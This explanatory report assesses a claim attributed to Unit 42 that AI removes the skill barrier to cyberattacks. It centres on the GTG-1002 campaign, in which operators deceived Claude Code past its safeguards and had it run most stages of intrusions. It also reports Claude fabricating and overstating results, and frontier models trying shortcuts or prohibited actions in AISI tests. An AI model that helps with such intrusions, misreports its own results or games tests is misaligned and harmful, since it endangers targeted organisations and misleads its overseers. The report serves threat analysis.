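# Unit 42's January 2026 claim that AI removes the skill barrier to large-scale cyberattacks

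## What was the AI-run attack on about 30 organizations?

According to press reports in January 2026, Unit 42, a division of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, said that criminals no longer need special skills to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. It also reportedly said that fully AI-driven attacks mark the start of a new era of automation.

Unit 42 is the incident response and threat intelligence arm of Palo Alto Networks (Computer Weekly, *Palo Alto Networks*, 2026). It helps organizations that have discovered an intruder in their systems work out what happened and remove the intruder, and it studies attacking groups and their methods. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), the unit responded to more than 750 major incidents in 2025, with targets in more than 50 countries. Its staff therefore see many real attacks, but Palo Alto Networks sells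 firewalls, monitoring software and other defences, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

The claim about criminals concerns the skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and experience a person needs to carry out a given attack. The barrier has several parts because a serious intrusion has several stages, together called the attack lifecycle. Attackers usually begin by studying the target from outside to learn which of its machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run (reconnaissance). Then they look for a weakness and use it to get in (exploitation). The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they collect passwords and other credentials and use them to get into others in the same organization (lateral movement). Finally, they find the data they want and copy it out (exfiltration).

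Michael Coates, a former chief information security officer, told Congress in December 2025 that a well-funded state or a competent criminal organization could manage every stage of a cyberattack, while a lone activist or an unsophisticated hacker mostly could not (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He thought this was "rapidly changing", and his main example was a campaign that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier.

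The attackers in that campaign used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, which can both write and run code. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. It plans and takes many steps towards a goal by itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The model picks an action, a tool performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many common tasks in an intrusion resemble programming tasks closely enough that Claude Code should be able to do them.

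### The campaign of September 2025

Nearly everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic, mainly from its 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, named the group behind it GTG-1002, and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company detected the attack within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it found, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

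The group targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at "as many as four", which would be about one target in eight. The intruders stole sensitive information in some of those cases. Anthropic told the newspaper that they had not successfully breached the US government, but would not say whether any part of it had been a target.

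Some later accounts overstated these numbers. CyberScoop's otherwise careful article, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, opens by saying that Anthropic claimed breaches of at least 30 organizations, when Anthropic had claimed about 30 attempts. Anthropic's blog post accompanying the report at first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is perhaps a thousandfold lower. The following week, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* (2025) still gave the rate as "thousands of actions per second".

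The operators first built what Anthropic calls a framework, which was software that divided an attack into small technical jobs, gave them to many instances of Claude, collected the results and tracked each attack's progress. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, since Anthropic trains it to refuse such requests. A person then entered the name of a target, and the framework began the attack. The table follows the stages in Anthropic's report.

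| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organizations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel and listed hundreds of services | Gave the initial direction and reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, wrote attack code for them and tested it | Approved the step from looking to attacking |
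| Lateral movement | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened and used them to reach further systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorized access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what the attackers would finally take |
| Keeping records | Wrote running notes on everything found and done | Used the notes to resume work and plan further operations |

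Claude did the most in the later stages. Inside one technology company, it queried databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked what it found, work that an intelligence service would otherwise give to analysts. A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions, but the written notes let the attack continue over several days without a person reconstructing where it stood. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

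The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting in. Its human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, and its human operator spent five to twenty minutes.

In *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, a 5 December post on Palo Alto Networks' blog, Nichols and Heartfield (2025) called the attack a "watershed moment". They distinguished a human in the loop, who must do some of the work for it to continue, from a human on the loop, who only supervises. They placed GTG-1002's operators in the supervisory role and wrote that a person controlled each transition between phases, "a thin layer of supervisory human control". They expected the need for even that layer to fade.

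Humans still played a part in the attack, however small. It was therefore not fully AI-driven, if that means AI chooses and executes every stage with no human decision after the start. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that "it's not fully automatic or fully agentic". A month before the January claim, Unit 42's parent company had also described the attack, the best-known case, in terms that fall short of "fully AI-driven" in this strict sense.

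### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

The most widely repeated figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but its meaning is unclear because Anthropic has applied it to several different totals. Anthropic's full report says that AI executed "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently", meaning the hands-on technical steps, and puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic's blog post says 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Graham, in written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, said 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and explained that the rest was people reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models.

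AI's share of the tasks depends on how finely one divides them. Counting a scan of a thousand machines as a thousand tasks instead of one makes that share much larger. Anthropic says it based its figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but its report contains no tally that a reader could check. The figure also doesn't seem to be a share of time. At the midpoints of the ranges in the two worked examples, the human operator was busy for about 4 or 5 percent of the total time, well under the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic estimates for people overall. The rest of the human effort presumably went into things like checking results. It seems best to read the figure as an informed estimate by the only organization that had the logs.

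The figure leaves out work that matters more for the January claim, most of all building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that "the hardest part of this entire system was building this framework". They also had to connect Claude to the hacking tools, which takes coding expertise and planning, according to the article. And they ran a large set of accounts behind a private network that disguised where the activity came from. All of this happened before or around the tactical work, so a measure of who did the tactical work cannot show how much skill the whole operation needed.

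The percentage also counts easy and hard work equally. If AI does the easy 90% of a job and a person does the hard 10%, the job still needs that person. Some of Claude's work was also worthless, such as its reports of successes that had not happened, and nothing suggests that Anthropic excluded this work from the percentage. The attackers could have automated some tasks without AI, since network scanners and password crackers ran unattended long before language models existed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in a comment quoted by CyberScoop that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" as opposed to ordinary tools.

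Another figure got less attention but is more useful for judging scale. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, on a preliminary estimate, the group used Claude to do the work of "a 10-person team managed by one human operator". If that is right, one capable person could do the work of ten, which is serious if there are already many capable people with bad intentions. The estimate doesn't show whether an unskilled person could have been the operator.

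Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report names three of them: approving the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorizing the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and deciding what data to take and keep. Choosing the target is an obvious fourth. Anthropic uses "campaign" for both the whole operation and the attack on a single target, but "per hacking campaign" reads more naturally in the second sense. If that is right, the operators made four to six important decisions for each attack that ran its full course, and fewer for those that failed early. The total for the whole operation would then be dozens, perhaps more than a hundred.

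Klein told The Wall Street Journal that these moments were brief. The person would tell the system to continue or not to continue, or would ask, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Unlike typing "continue", noticing that something looks wrong requires some idea of what the correct result would be.

### False results and borrowed tools

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attack. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented some publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

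It is hard to say how much skill the checking took, because Anthropic does not break the errors down by type. Some false claims are easy to catch. For example, a program can test a password as well as a person can. Others take judgement, such as deciding whether a document is secret or has long been on the company's website. The errors also came from a model of September 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

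The attackers relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", according to Anthropic. These are free programs that security professionals use to test defences with the owner's permission. Most were network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Claude wrote attack code for particular flaws, but Graham testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack technique. The group built its own framework, and the custom work in it went into connecting existing tools.

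Anthropic said the use of commodity tools suggests that the method could spread quickly, because others could copy it without secret tools. Nichols and Heartfield conceded that such tools "may not seem particularly novel" but said the advance was in how Claude coordinated them across the stages of an attack. Several critics took the ordinary tools as a sign that the attack was not very significant.

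Both sides are partly right. If the tools were always free and unskilled people still could not run this kind of campaign, then the barrier was knowing which tools to use, in what order, and how to interpret the output. Claude supplied much of that knowledge during the attack, which is the best support this case gives to the claim that AI removes the skill barrier. But skilled people had designed the system Claude worked in and were there to catch its mistakes.

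### What the critics said

Security researchers received the report poorly, and some were scathing. Their most common complaint was that nobody could check it. Investigators who publish an account of an intrusion normally include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers or the fingerprints of files they left behind. Anthropic's report includes none. Murray explains that an organization that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it, and that without them it has no way to tell.

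The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", as CyberScoop reported. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted harsher criticism from a specialist who writes as djnn, who said the paper "smells like bullshit" and lacked, among other things, the names of the tools and any advice on how a defender might recognize an AI agent in a network. The Stack also pointed to a report from the previous month by the security firm Volexity, about a different group that Volexity believed was using language models. That report included indicators of compromise, so it was evidently possible to publish them in an AI case.

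Klein replied, also in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but said "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public." Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, because those partners could look for the same attackers, but other organizations still could not and had to take Anthropic's account on trust.

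Publishing indicators such as addresses and file fingerprints could have shown that an intrusion took place and linked it to a group, but it could hardly have settled the main question of whether a person or a model decided what to do next. Answering that requires the record of what the operators asked and what Claude did, which Anthropic holds. Easterly, who gave the company credit for disclosing the attack at all, asked for something closer to that record: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in.

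Later references to the case do not add independent evidence either. The American non-profit MITRE lists more than two dozen techniques from the operation in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker methods. The entry helps compare this attack with others and supplies a mapping that djnn had found lacking in Anthropic's report, but MITRE drew it from that same report. Nichols and Heartfield say that the AI Incident Database is tracking the event independently, but that database collects published reports, including the Wall Street Journal article, which relies largely on interviews with Anthropic's staff.

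Other critics doubted that the model could have performed so well. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated his remarks from Ars Technica. Murray raised a similar doubt about reliability and suggested that false results might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. But Anthropic's account describes a tool that often misreported its own results, in a campaign that failed against most of its targets. A spy who gets into four organizations out of thirty may be quite satisfied, even though a programmer would stop using an agent that failed that often.

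Anthropic's motives also came under suspicion. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published open models, so both companies had an interest in the dispute. Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it already favoured. In his testimony about the attack, Graham asked Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. These interests are a reason to be less confident in the interpretive parts of Anthropic's account, such as "minimal human oversight", than in the plain facts, though they don't show that the account is false.

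The objections weaken any precise estimate of how much of the attack AI ran, including the 80 to 90 percent figure, but they leave the basic account intact. Beaumont, Easterly and Murray offered no evidence that the campaign didn't happen, and Anthropic volunteered several facts that made it look less impressive.

### Who the operators were

Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security the grounds for blaming China. He said the network that hid the attackers' location was sophisticated and left technical evidence, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that they worked from nine to six "like a standard bureaucrat", with weekends off, and that there was other evidence he could not disclose. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal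 that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to "smear and slander" China.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it could have used a private one that no American company was watching. She told CyberScoop that the attackers perhaps "did want to be seen". Graham's simpler explanation was that they used an American model because it was the best available. His explanation fits better with the effort they made to hide.

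Which country was behind the attack matters less to the January claim than the resources the operators had. Even if Anthropic had the country wrong and the operators were a criminal gang, they would still have designed a complex piece of software, run a disguised network with many accounts, and known enough to question Claude's results. Graham's summary was that current models can uplift "dedicated, sophisticated groups". In this field, uplift means how much more often the same kind of person succeeds at a task with AI than without it, and these operators were already good at the task.

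Anthropic went further in its report, writing that the barriers to sophisticated attacks "have dropped substantially" and that less experienced groups "can now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". The report describes no such group doing so, but it could plausibly happen. Building the framework was the hard part, and after that an operator could launch an attack "literally with the click of a button", as Klein told The Wall Street Journal. Software of this kind can be copied or sold, and a buyer would need much less skill than the builder, though someone would still have to judge the results for as long as the model kept inventing them.

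GTG-1002 built its own framework, and no one has shown that the group shared it. The case is good evidence that by September 2025 an AI agent could carry out most of the technical steps of a real intrusion under light supervision. It is much weaker evidence about what a criminal without the group's skills could have done with the same agent.

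## What did Unit 42 claim in January 2026, and how was it reported?

According to the only available summary of the January claim, criminals no longer need special skills to attack at scale, and fully AI-driven attacks mark the start of a new era of automation. Searches in English, Spanish and Portuguese found neither a Unit 42 text with this wording nor a press article quoting one, so the exact date, author and supporting evidence are unknown. It is also unclear whether the word "fully", on which much of the claim depends, came from Unit 42 or from a journalist.

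A list of Unit 42's posts on the Palo Alto Networks blog shows five from 20 to 30 January 2026, on subjects such as a flaw in industrial control software and Russian threats to the Winter Olympics. None matches the claim. The closest, from 22 January, describes malicious web pages that get a language model to write code inside the visitor's browser. Unit 42 may still have made the claim in an earlier post, since the list goes back only to 20 January, or in an interview or a press release that a regional office sent to journalists.

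The company did make a different, well-documented statement about AI at the start of January. Wendi Whitmore, its chief security intelligence officer, told The Register that AI agents were becoming a major internal risk for companies, according to SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026). She was talking about agents that companies install for their own use, which can gain wide access to data and systems without proper oversight, so her warning has little to do with how much skill an attacker needs.

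The summary of the January claim also mentions an AI-run attack on about 30 organizations, which is very probably the GTG-1002 campaign. The number matches Anthropic's, and Nichols and Heartfield had written about that campaign on the company's blog a month earlier, calling it the first public report of an AI agent attacking several organizations. Without the January text, this remains an inference. If it is right, Unit 42 was commenting on an attack that Anthropic had found and only Anthropic had logs for. A reader who knows that Unit 42 handles hundreds of break-ins a year could easily assume the claim summarized those cases.

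### Three claims in one

The summary runs together three statements about skill, autonomy and a new era, and each could be true while the others are false.

Saying that criminals *no longer need* special skills means that AI has removed the skill barrier altogether. For that to be true, an untrained person would have to be able to complete a large attack with AI's help, including the parts that GTG-1002's operators handled themselves, such as building the system, disguising where the activity came from and noticing when the model's results were wrong. Ordinary criminals would also have to be able to do this with the AI available to them. The weaker claim that AI *lowers* the barrier needs far less evidence. It would be true if a mediocre hacker could now manage somewhat harder targets, and hardly anyone in the field disputes it.

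The statement about autonomy is easier to prove in one respect, because a single real attack with no human decision after the start would show that fully AI-driven attacks are possible. Confirming that no human made a decision would require the attacker's logs. GTG-1002 doesn't qualify, because its operators approved the main steps.

The claim of a new era, by contrast, is about attacks in general, so one case can't establish it. AI-run attacks would have to be common, or at least becoming so, and they would have to differ in some lasting way from the automation that attackers already had. Nichols and Heartfield suggest that this difference might be autonomy. They distinguish automated systems, such as scripts and decision trees, which speed up a particular task but don't carry over to other situations, from autonomous systems, which adapt as they go. On their account, "a new era of automation"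 is a slightly odd name for the change.

These could occur separately. A chatbot that coached a beginner through an intrusion step by step would reduce the need for skill without any autonomy. GTG-1002 was close to the reverse, since capable people used AI with a great deal of autonomy. Attacks could also become so much faster that defenders had to change how they work, even if the same skilled people were still running the attacks.

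### What the company had published before January

Unit 42 had been making a version of the skill claim since at least November 2025, in research on "malicious" or "dark" LLMs. These are language models built or altered to lack the usual safeguards, and criminals can use them to write fraudulent emails and malware. Expert Insights' *Malicious LLMs Put Advanced Cyber Tools in the Hands of Inexperienced Hackers* (2025) reported that such models let low-skilled attackers perform tasks that used to require high skill. It said that two of them, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, could help with an attack from start to finish. ITdaily's *Rise of dark LLMs lowers the barrier to cyberattacks* covered the same line of research and described a fast-growing market for these models.

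Both articles are about models that criminals consult, whereas in the GTG-1002 campaign an agent did the work. The articles also describe a lower barrier or threshold, while the January claim, as summarized, is the much stronger one that criminals need no special skills.

Palo Alto Networks had written about attacks without people even earlier. Its 2025 publication *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* described agents as systems that "have the potential to independently execute multistep operations", from choosing targets to changing tactics during an attack. It predicted a surge in self-directed attacks as such agents became easier to get. The framework in the title was Unit 42's own research project.

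The closest thing to a basis for the January claim is a post that Nichols and Heartfield published on the company's corporate blog on 5 December 2025, under a heading for points of view. The post differs from the January claim on each of the three points.

Nichols and Heartfield wrote almost nothing about skill. They expected more attackers to adopt agents, but they didn't say that unskilled criminals could now run a campaign like this one. Anthropic had come closer in its own report, writing that less experienced groups "can now potentially" carry out such attacks. Without the word "potentially", that statement is very similar to the January claim. The claim may have arisen from dropping that word, though this is only a guess.

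The post is inconsistent about how autonomous the agent was. Its main text describes the "thin layer" of human control, but other passages suggest much less human involvement. Nichols and Heartfield referred to "negligible human supervision" and wrote that the agent mapped its targets' systems "without human guidance", whereas in Anthropic's account people gave the initial direction and reviewed the findings. They also argued that if an attacker uses agents for "90% of the attack lifecycle", defenders should use agents for 90% of their own work. Anthropic's figure was 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, so they took the top of that range and applied it to the whole attack.

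The key takeaways at the end of the post describe the agent as orchestrating and executing "all key phases of the attack" and omit the human approvals. Someone who read only the takeaways could reasonably conclude that the attack was fully AI-driven.

Nichols and Heartfield made the boldest claims about the new era. They wrote that the campaign marked the end of the need for a human in the loop, and that autonomous attackers had gone from speculation to an active threat. The claim about autonomous attackers is fair, if "autonomous" allows for some supervision. The claim that a human is no longer needed is doubtful even for GTG-1002, because Anthropic said that the operators had to validate every result Claude gave them. Nichols and Heartfield also generalized about attackers from a single campaign, and they had no data on how many others were working this way.

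### What Unit 42 said during the rest of 2026

Unit 42 may have said in January that criminals no longer needed special skills, but its publications over the next six months were much more restrained.

In February, Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* listed AI first among four major trends and called it "a force multiplier for threat actors". A force multiplier makes an existing force more effective, so the phrase implies that AI helps already capable attackers get more done. The report emphasized speed. The second trend was identity: attackers increasingly log in with stolen credentials, which doesn't depend on AI.

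The publicity around the report went a little further. In a Palo Alto Networks press release of 17 February, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*, Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42's consulting and threat intelligence work, said attackers were "utilizing autonomous AI agents" as they went after credentials. The release also referred to an era of accelerated attacks. That era is new in its speed, but attacks can become much faster while people still direct them.

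Unit 42 also published a case that month in which AI helped a criminal with little skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* reported that the criminal had a language model write an extortion script, then read it word for word on video while visibly drunk. The model supplied deadlines and pressure tactics, which can frighten a victim but don't give an attacker access to a network.

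The most cautious statement came in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an opinion piece that was online by mid-July. An intern at the company had asked two senior colleagues what had changed since the February report. One of them, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, thought AI-assisted attacks did not yet call for organizations to redesign their defence strategy. Attackers were using AI to lower the barrier to entry and streamline some stages, but Unit 42 "has not observed a meaningful shift in capabilities". The campaigns seen so far were at an early stage and had not had major effects.

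Piazza also thought press coverage made AI-enabled attacks look more common than they were, partly because of a hype cycle driven by market demand for "AI impact". This view is notable because Piazza is a director at a security company, which gains from that demand. It is also hard to reconcile with the January claim, which supposedly came from the same unit half a year earlier.

Piazza mainly argued that the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's. A server with an unpatched flaw is vulnerable to the same exploit whether a person or a model sends it. This is a good reason to think that familiar defences still work, but a weaker reply to the claim about skill, because the techniques can stay the same while more people become able to use them. Piazza seems to have seen this, since he warned that organizations relying on detection and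 response could struggle if AI let attackers work faster or at greater scale. He added that his assessment was likely to change as more attackers adopted AI.

The other colleague, Richard Emerson, a senior manager at Unit 42, put more weight on what agents could already do. He described a ransomware case in which an AI agent operated across the whole attack lifecycle but was not fully autonomous. An agent can take part in every stage while a person still makes some of the decisions, a distinction readers would miss in a headline about an "end-to-end AI attack". Emerson thought the capability for fully autonomous attacks was still emerging, so on his view an announcement in January that they had already begun a new era was premature.

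The two men's account also differs from the February report on whether AI has created new ways for attackers to get in. The report said that AI was "introducing new vectors", while Emerson and Piazza agreed that it had not introduced fundamentally different ones. The word "fundamentally" may reconcile the two statements, but someone who read only the report would expect more novelty than Unit 42's own specialists saw a few months later.

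#### August: a stronger warning

By early August, Piazza was describing a more serious case. An AI agent used by attackers had accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which publicly exposed their working files. Piazza told IT Brew (*Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*) that his team could read the configuration files and the attackers' instructions to the language models. The attackers had tried to exploit more than 400 targets.

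This was better evidence than Unit 42 could have had for GTG-1002, because only Anthropic held the records of that attack. In this case, a security company that had no part in making the model obtained comparable records by luck. The records also show that people were giving the agent instructions, so "autonomous" in the headline needs the usual caution.

Later that month, the unit's leaders used much stronger language. Rubin said "without exaggeration" that Unit 42 believed this was "a generational shift in cybersecurity", as Matt Kapko reported on 27 August in CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. Kapko gave two grounds for the alarm: Unit 42's internal tests of the most advanced AI models, and attackers' use of commercially available AI tools. Only attackers' use of AI tools bears on whether a new era has started, because the tests show what a model can do for a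 skilled security team with good access to it, not what criminals are doing.

Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, came closest to repeating the January claim about skill. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that DeGrippo said a lone attacker with such AI could operate at the level of a state or a criminal group "without the need for extensive training or experience". Michael Coates had warned Congress in December 2025 that things were moving in this direction, and DeGrippo was in effect saying that this was now possible.

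DeGrippo's version is narrower than the January one in two ways. Someone without *extensive* training may still have some, and "such AI" refers to the newest models, which can find security flaws very quickly, according to the article. Cybersecurity Dive reported that those models raised the stakes further, though states and criminals had been adding AI to their tools for years. The August statement could therefore be right about the AI of August 2026 without supporting a claim about what criminals could do in January.

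Part of Unit 42 remained cautious even then. On 25 August, two days before Kapko's article, Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) described most AI-enabled malware as proof of concept. Only 12 of its 405 samples had turned up on protected computers. This doesn't directly contradict Rubin or DeGrippo, because attackers can also use AI without building it into malware, by having an agent run ordinary hacking tools from their own machines. GTG-1002 worked this way, so a count of malware samples would miss it.

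The change between July and August looks at least partly like a real revision. Piazza had said that his view would probably change, and by August Unit 42 had newer models to test and a captured set of attackers' files. But the speakers and settings were also different. Piazza and Emerson were answering a colleague's questions about what investigators had seen, while Rubin and DeGrippo were warning the press about what they expected to happen.

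#### November: autonomous agents in the present tense

By November, Unit 42 was writing about autonomous attacks as something it regularly tracked. Its *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, is about attackers who used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. This is relevant to skill as well as autonomy because these attackers could start from a framework that was free to download, while GTG-1002 had to build its own.

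Twelve days later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across different platforms. The agents used standard tools, as Claude had in 2025, and left distinctive traces that defenders could look for.

These two publications fit the January claim better than anything Unit 42 is known to have published at the time, but they use the term "autonomous", not "fully AI-driven". In both, the attackers deployed the agents, and an agent can breach a system by itself after a person has chosen the target.

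### How the press reported it

No known press account covers the January claim, so there is no direct evidence of how journalists reported it. Coverage of GTG-1002 and of Unit 42's other work does show where reporting tends to become inaccurate. The table compares five accounts, and only the first three are about the attack on roughly 30 organizations.

| Account | Subject | Who found the attack | Attempts or breaches | Role of people | Voices include |
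|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 2025 | GTG-1002 | Anthropic | About 30 targets, as many as four breached | Brief decisions at key moments | Anthropic staff, a Chinese embassy spokesman |
| CyberScoop, 2025 | GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Opens with at least 30 breaches | Large, and the headline says so | Anthropic staff, several outside researchers |
| AI Agent Store, January 2026 | GTG-1002, beside Whitmore's warning | Not stated | 30 break-ins | Not stated | Whitmore |
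| Radar Tecnológico, undated | Unit 42's 2025 framework | No specific attack | None given | Agents act "without direct human intervention" | No named person |
| IT Brew, August 2026 | A different campaign | Unit 42 | More than 400 attempts | Headline calls the campaign autonomous | Piazza |

The most common mistake is to report targets as victims. AI Agent Store's *AI Agent News Today* (2026), a newsletter of 5 January, reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to "break into 30 companies and government agencies". If the Journal's maximum of four is right, the newsletter overstated the number of break-ins more than sevenfold. Reports that 30 organizations were infiltrated or breached make the same error. The error matters for the January claim because it makes the tool look almost unstoppable, when four successes out of 30 would suggest that it usually failed.

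Headlines and summaries from security companies can also blur the difference between attempted and successful attacks. The title of Unit 42's article of 12 November says that attackers used AI to "target" three sectors, while its short description says they used AI to "autonomously breach" targets there. Both may be accurate if the attackers breached some of their targets, but a journalist working from the description alone could report every target as a breach. IT Brew was more careful and wrote that the attackers in its story "tried to exploit" more than 400 targets.

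The newsletter also put the Claude attack directly below a warning from a Palo Alto Networks executive and didn't mention that Anthropic had found and disclosed the attack. A hurried reader could credit the discovery to Palo Alto Networks. The newsletter is a minor source, and nothing connects it to the January claim, but it shows how reporting can blur the line between one company's opinion and another company's evidence.

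The change from "80 to 90 percent" to "fully" is harder to trace. It may have come from the takeaways in Nichols and Heartfield's post or from Unit 42's earlier work on agents. Latin American coverage of that earlier work shows how the change could happen. It can't have come from a careful reading of Anthropic's statements, because Anthropic's Jacob Klein had said outright that the attack was not fully automatic.

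Radar Tecnológico's *New autonomous AI cyberattacks challenge global security* tells Colombian readers about the attack framework that Unit 42 developed in 2025. Palo Alto Networks had written about what agents had the potential to do, but the article says the research reveals how cybercriminals "are beginning to leverage" them. It also says a single agent can begin an intrusion, assess its progress and change its strategy without direct supervision. The article ends by referring to "this new era of agentic AI-driven attacks", but it describes no actual attack of this kind and quotes no outside expert who might question whether one had taken place.

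A Latin American outlet had already presented a Unit 42 research project as news of a new era of attacks without people. The Colombian article doesn't cover the January claim and contains nothing about criminals no longer needing skills. It includes Palo Alto Networks' recommendations for Colombian organizations and a description of the unified security platform the company was developing, so its material probably came largely from the company. If the January claim reached the region's press in the same way, coverage of it might have looked similar, with the company's forecast written in the present tense and no one from outside the company asking how many such attacks there had been.

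## Which attacker skills can AI replace?

AI can replace much of the technical skill in an attack, but it replaces some skills far more fully than others. By December 2026 the best models could find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and take over a simulated company network without help. They were less reliable at staying undetected, and tests barely measure whether they can choose victims or turn access into money.

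Most of these results come from models working alone. The January claim was about criminals, so a more relevant test is whether AI lets people carry out attacks they would fail at without it.

### Uplift and test scores

Researchers measure uplift by subtracting the success rate of people without AI from that of people with it. If 10 of 100 beginners complete an attack without AI and 30 of another 100 complete it with AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The two groups have to be alike in other respects, and random assignment is the best way to make them so. If people choose whether to use AI, the more motivated ones may choose it, and some of the success that comes from their motivation will be attributed to AI.

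The same model can help some people much more than others. An expert who already succeeds 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, while a beginner who can't follow the model's answers may gain nothing. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers launch more attacks faster. This distinction is relevant to the January claim because AI could give experts plenty of throughput uplift without making beginners more capable.

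A model's score on a cyber test is the share of tasks it completes by itself, not its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person can do. A model that scores 90 percent gives little uplift if beginners can already do those tasks with free software, while a model that fails every complete attack may give a lot if it can explain the one step where a person is stuck.

Scores also depend on test conditions. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security-testing company Irregular. They found that recent models succeed more often when allowed to process more text, so a test with a low limit can understate what a model can do. Cheating can inflate scores. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models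 in one set of AISI tests tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. Criminals wouldn't mind a model doing this, but a model that gets the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

Estimating uplift from a benchmark score takes judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a method that starts with the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how a model with a given score would change each factor in that risk, with ranges to show their uncertainty. These estimates can be useful, but they rest on the experts' opinions about attackers whom nobody has tested.

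### Studies of people with and without AI

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. The challenges made up three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

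On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced differences of that size. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI left each group small.

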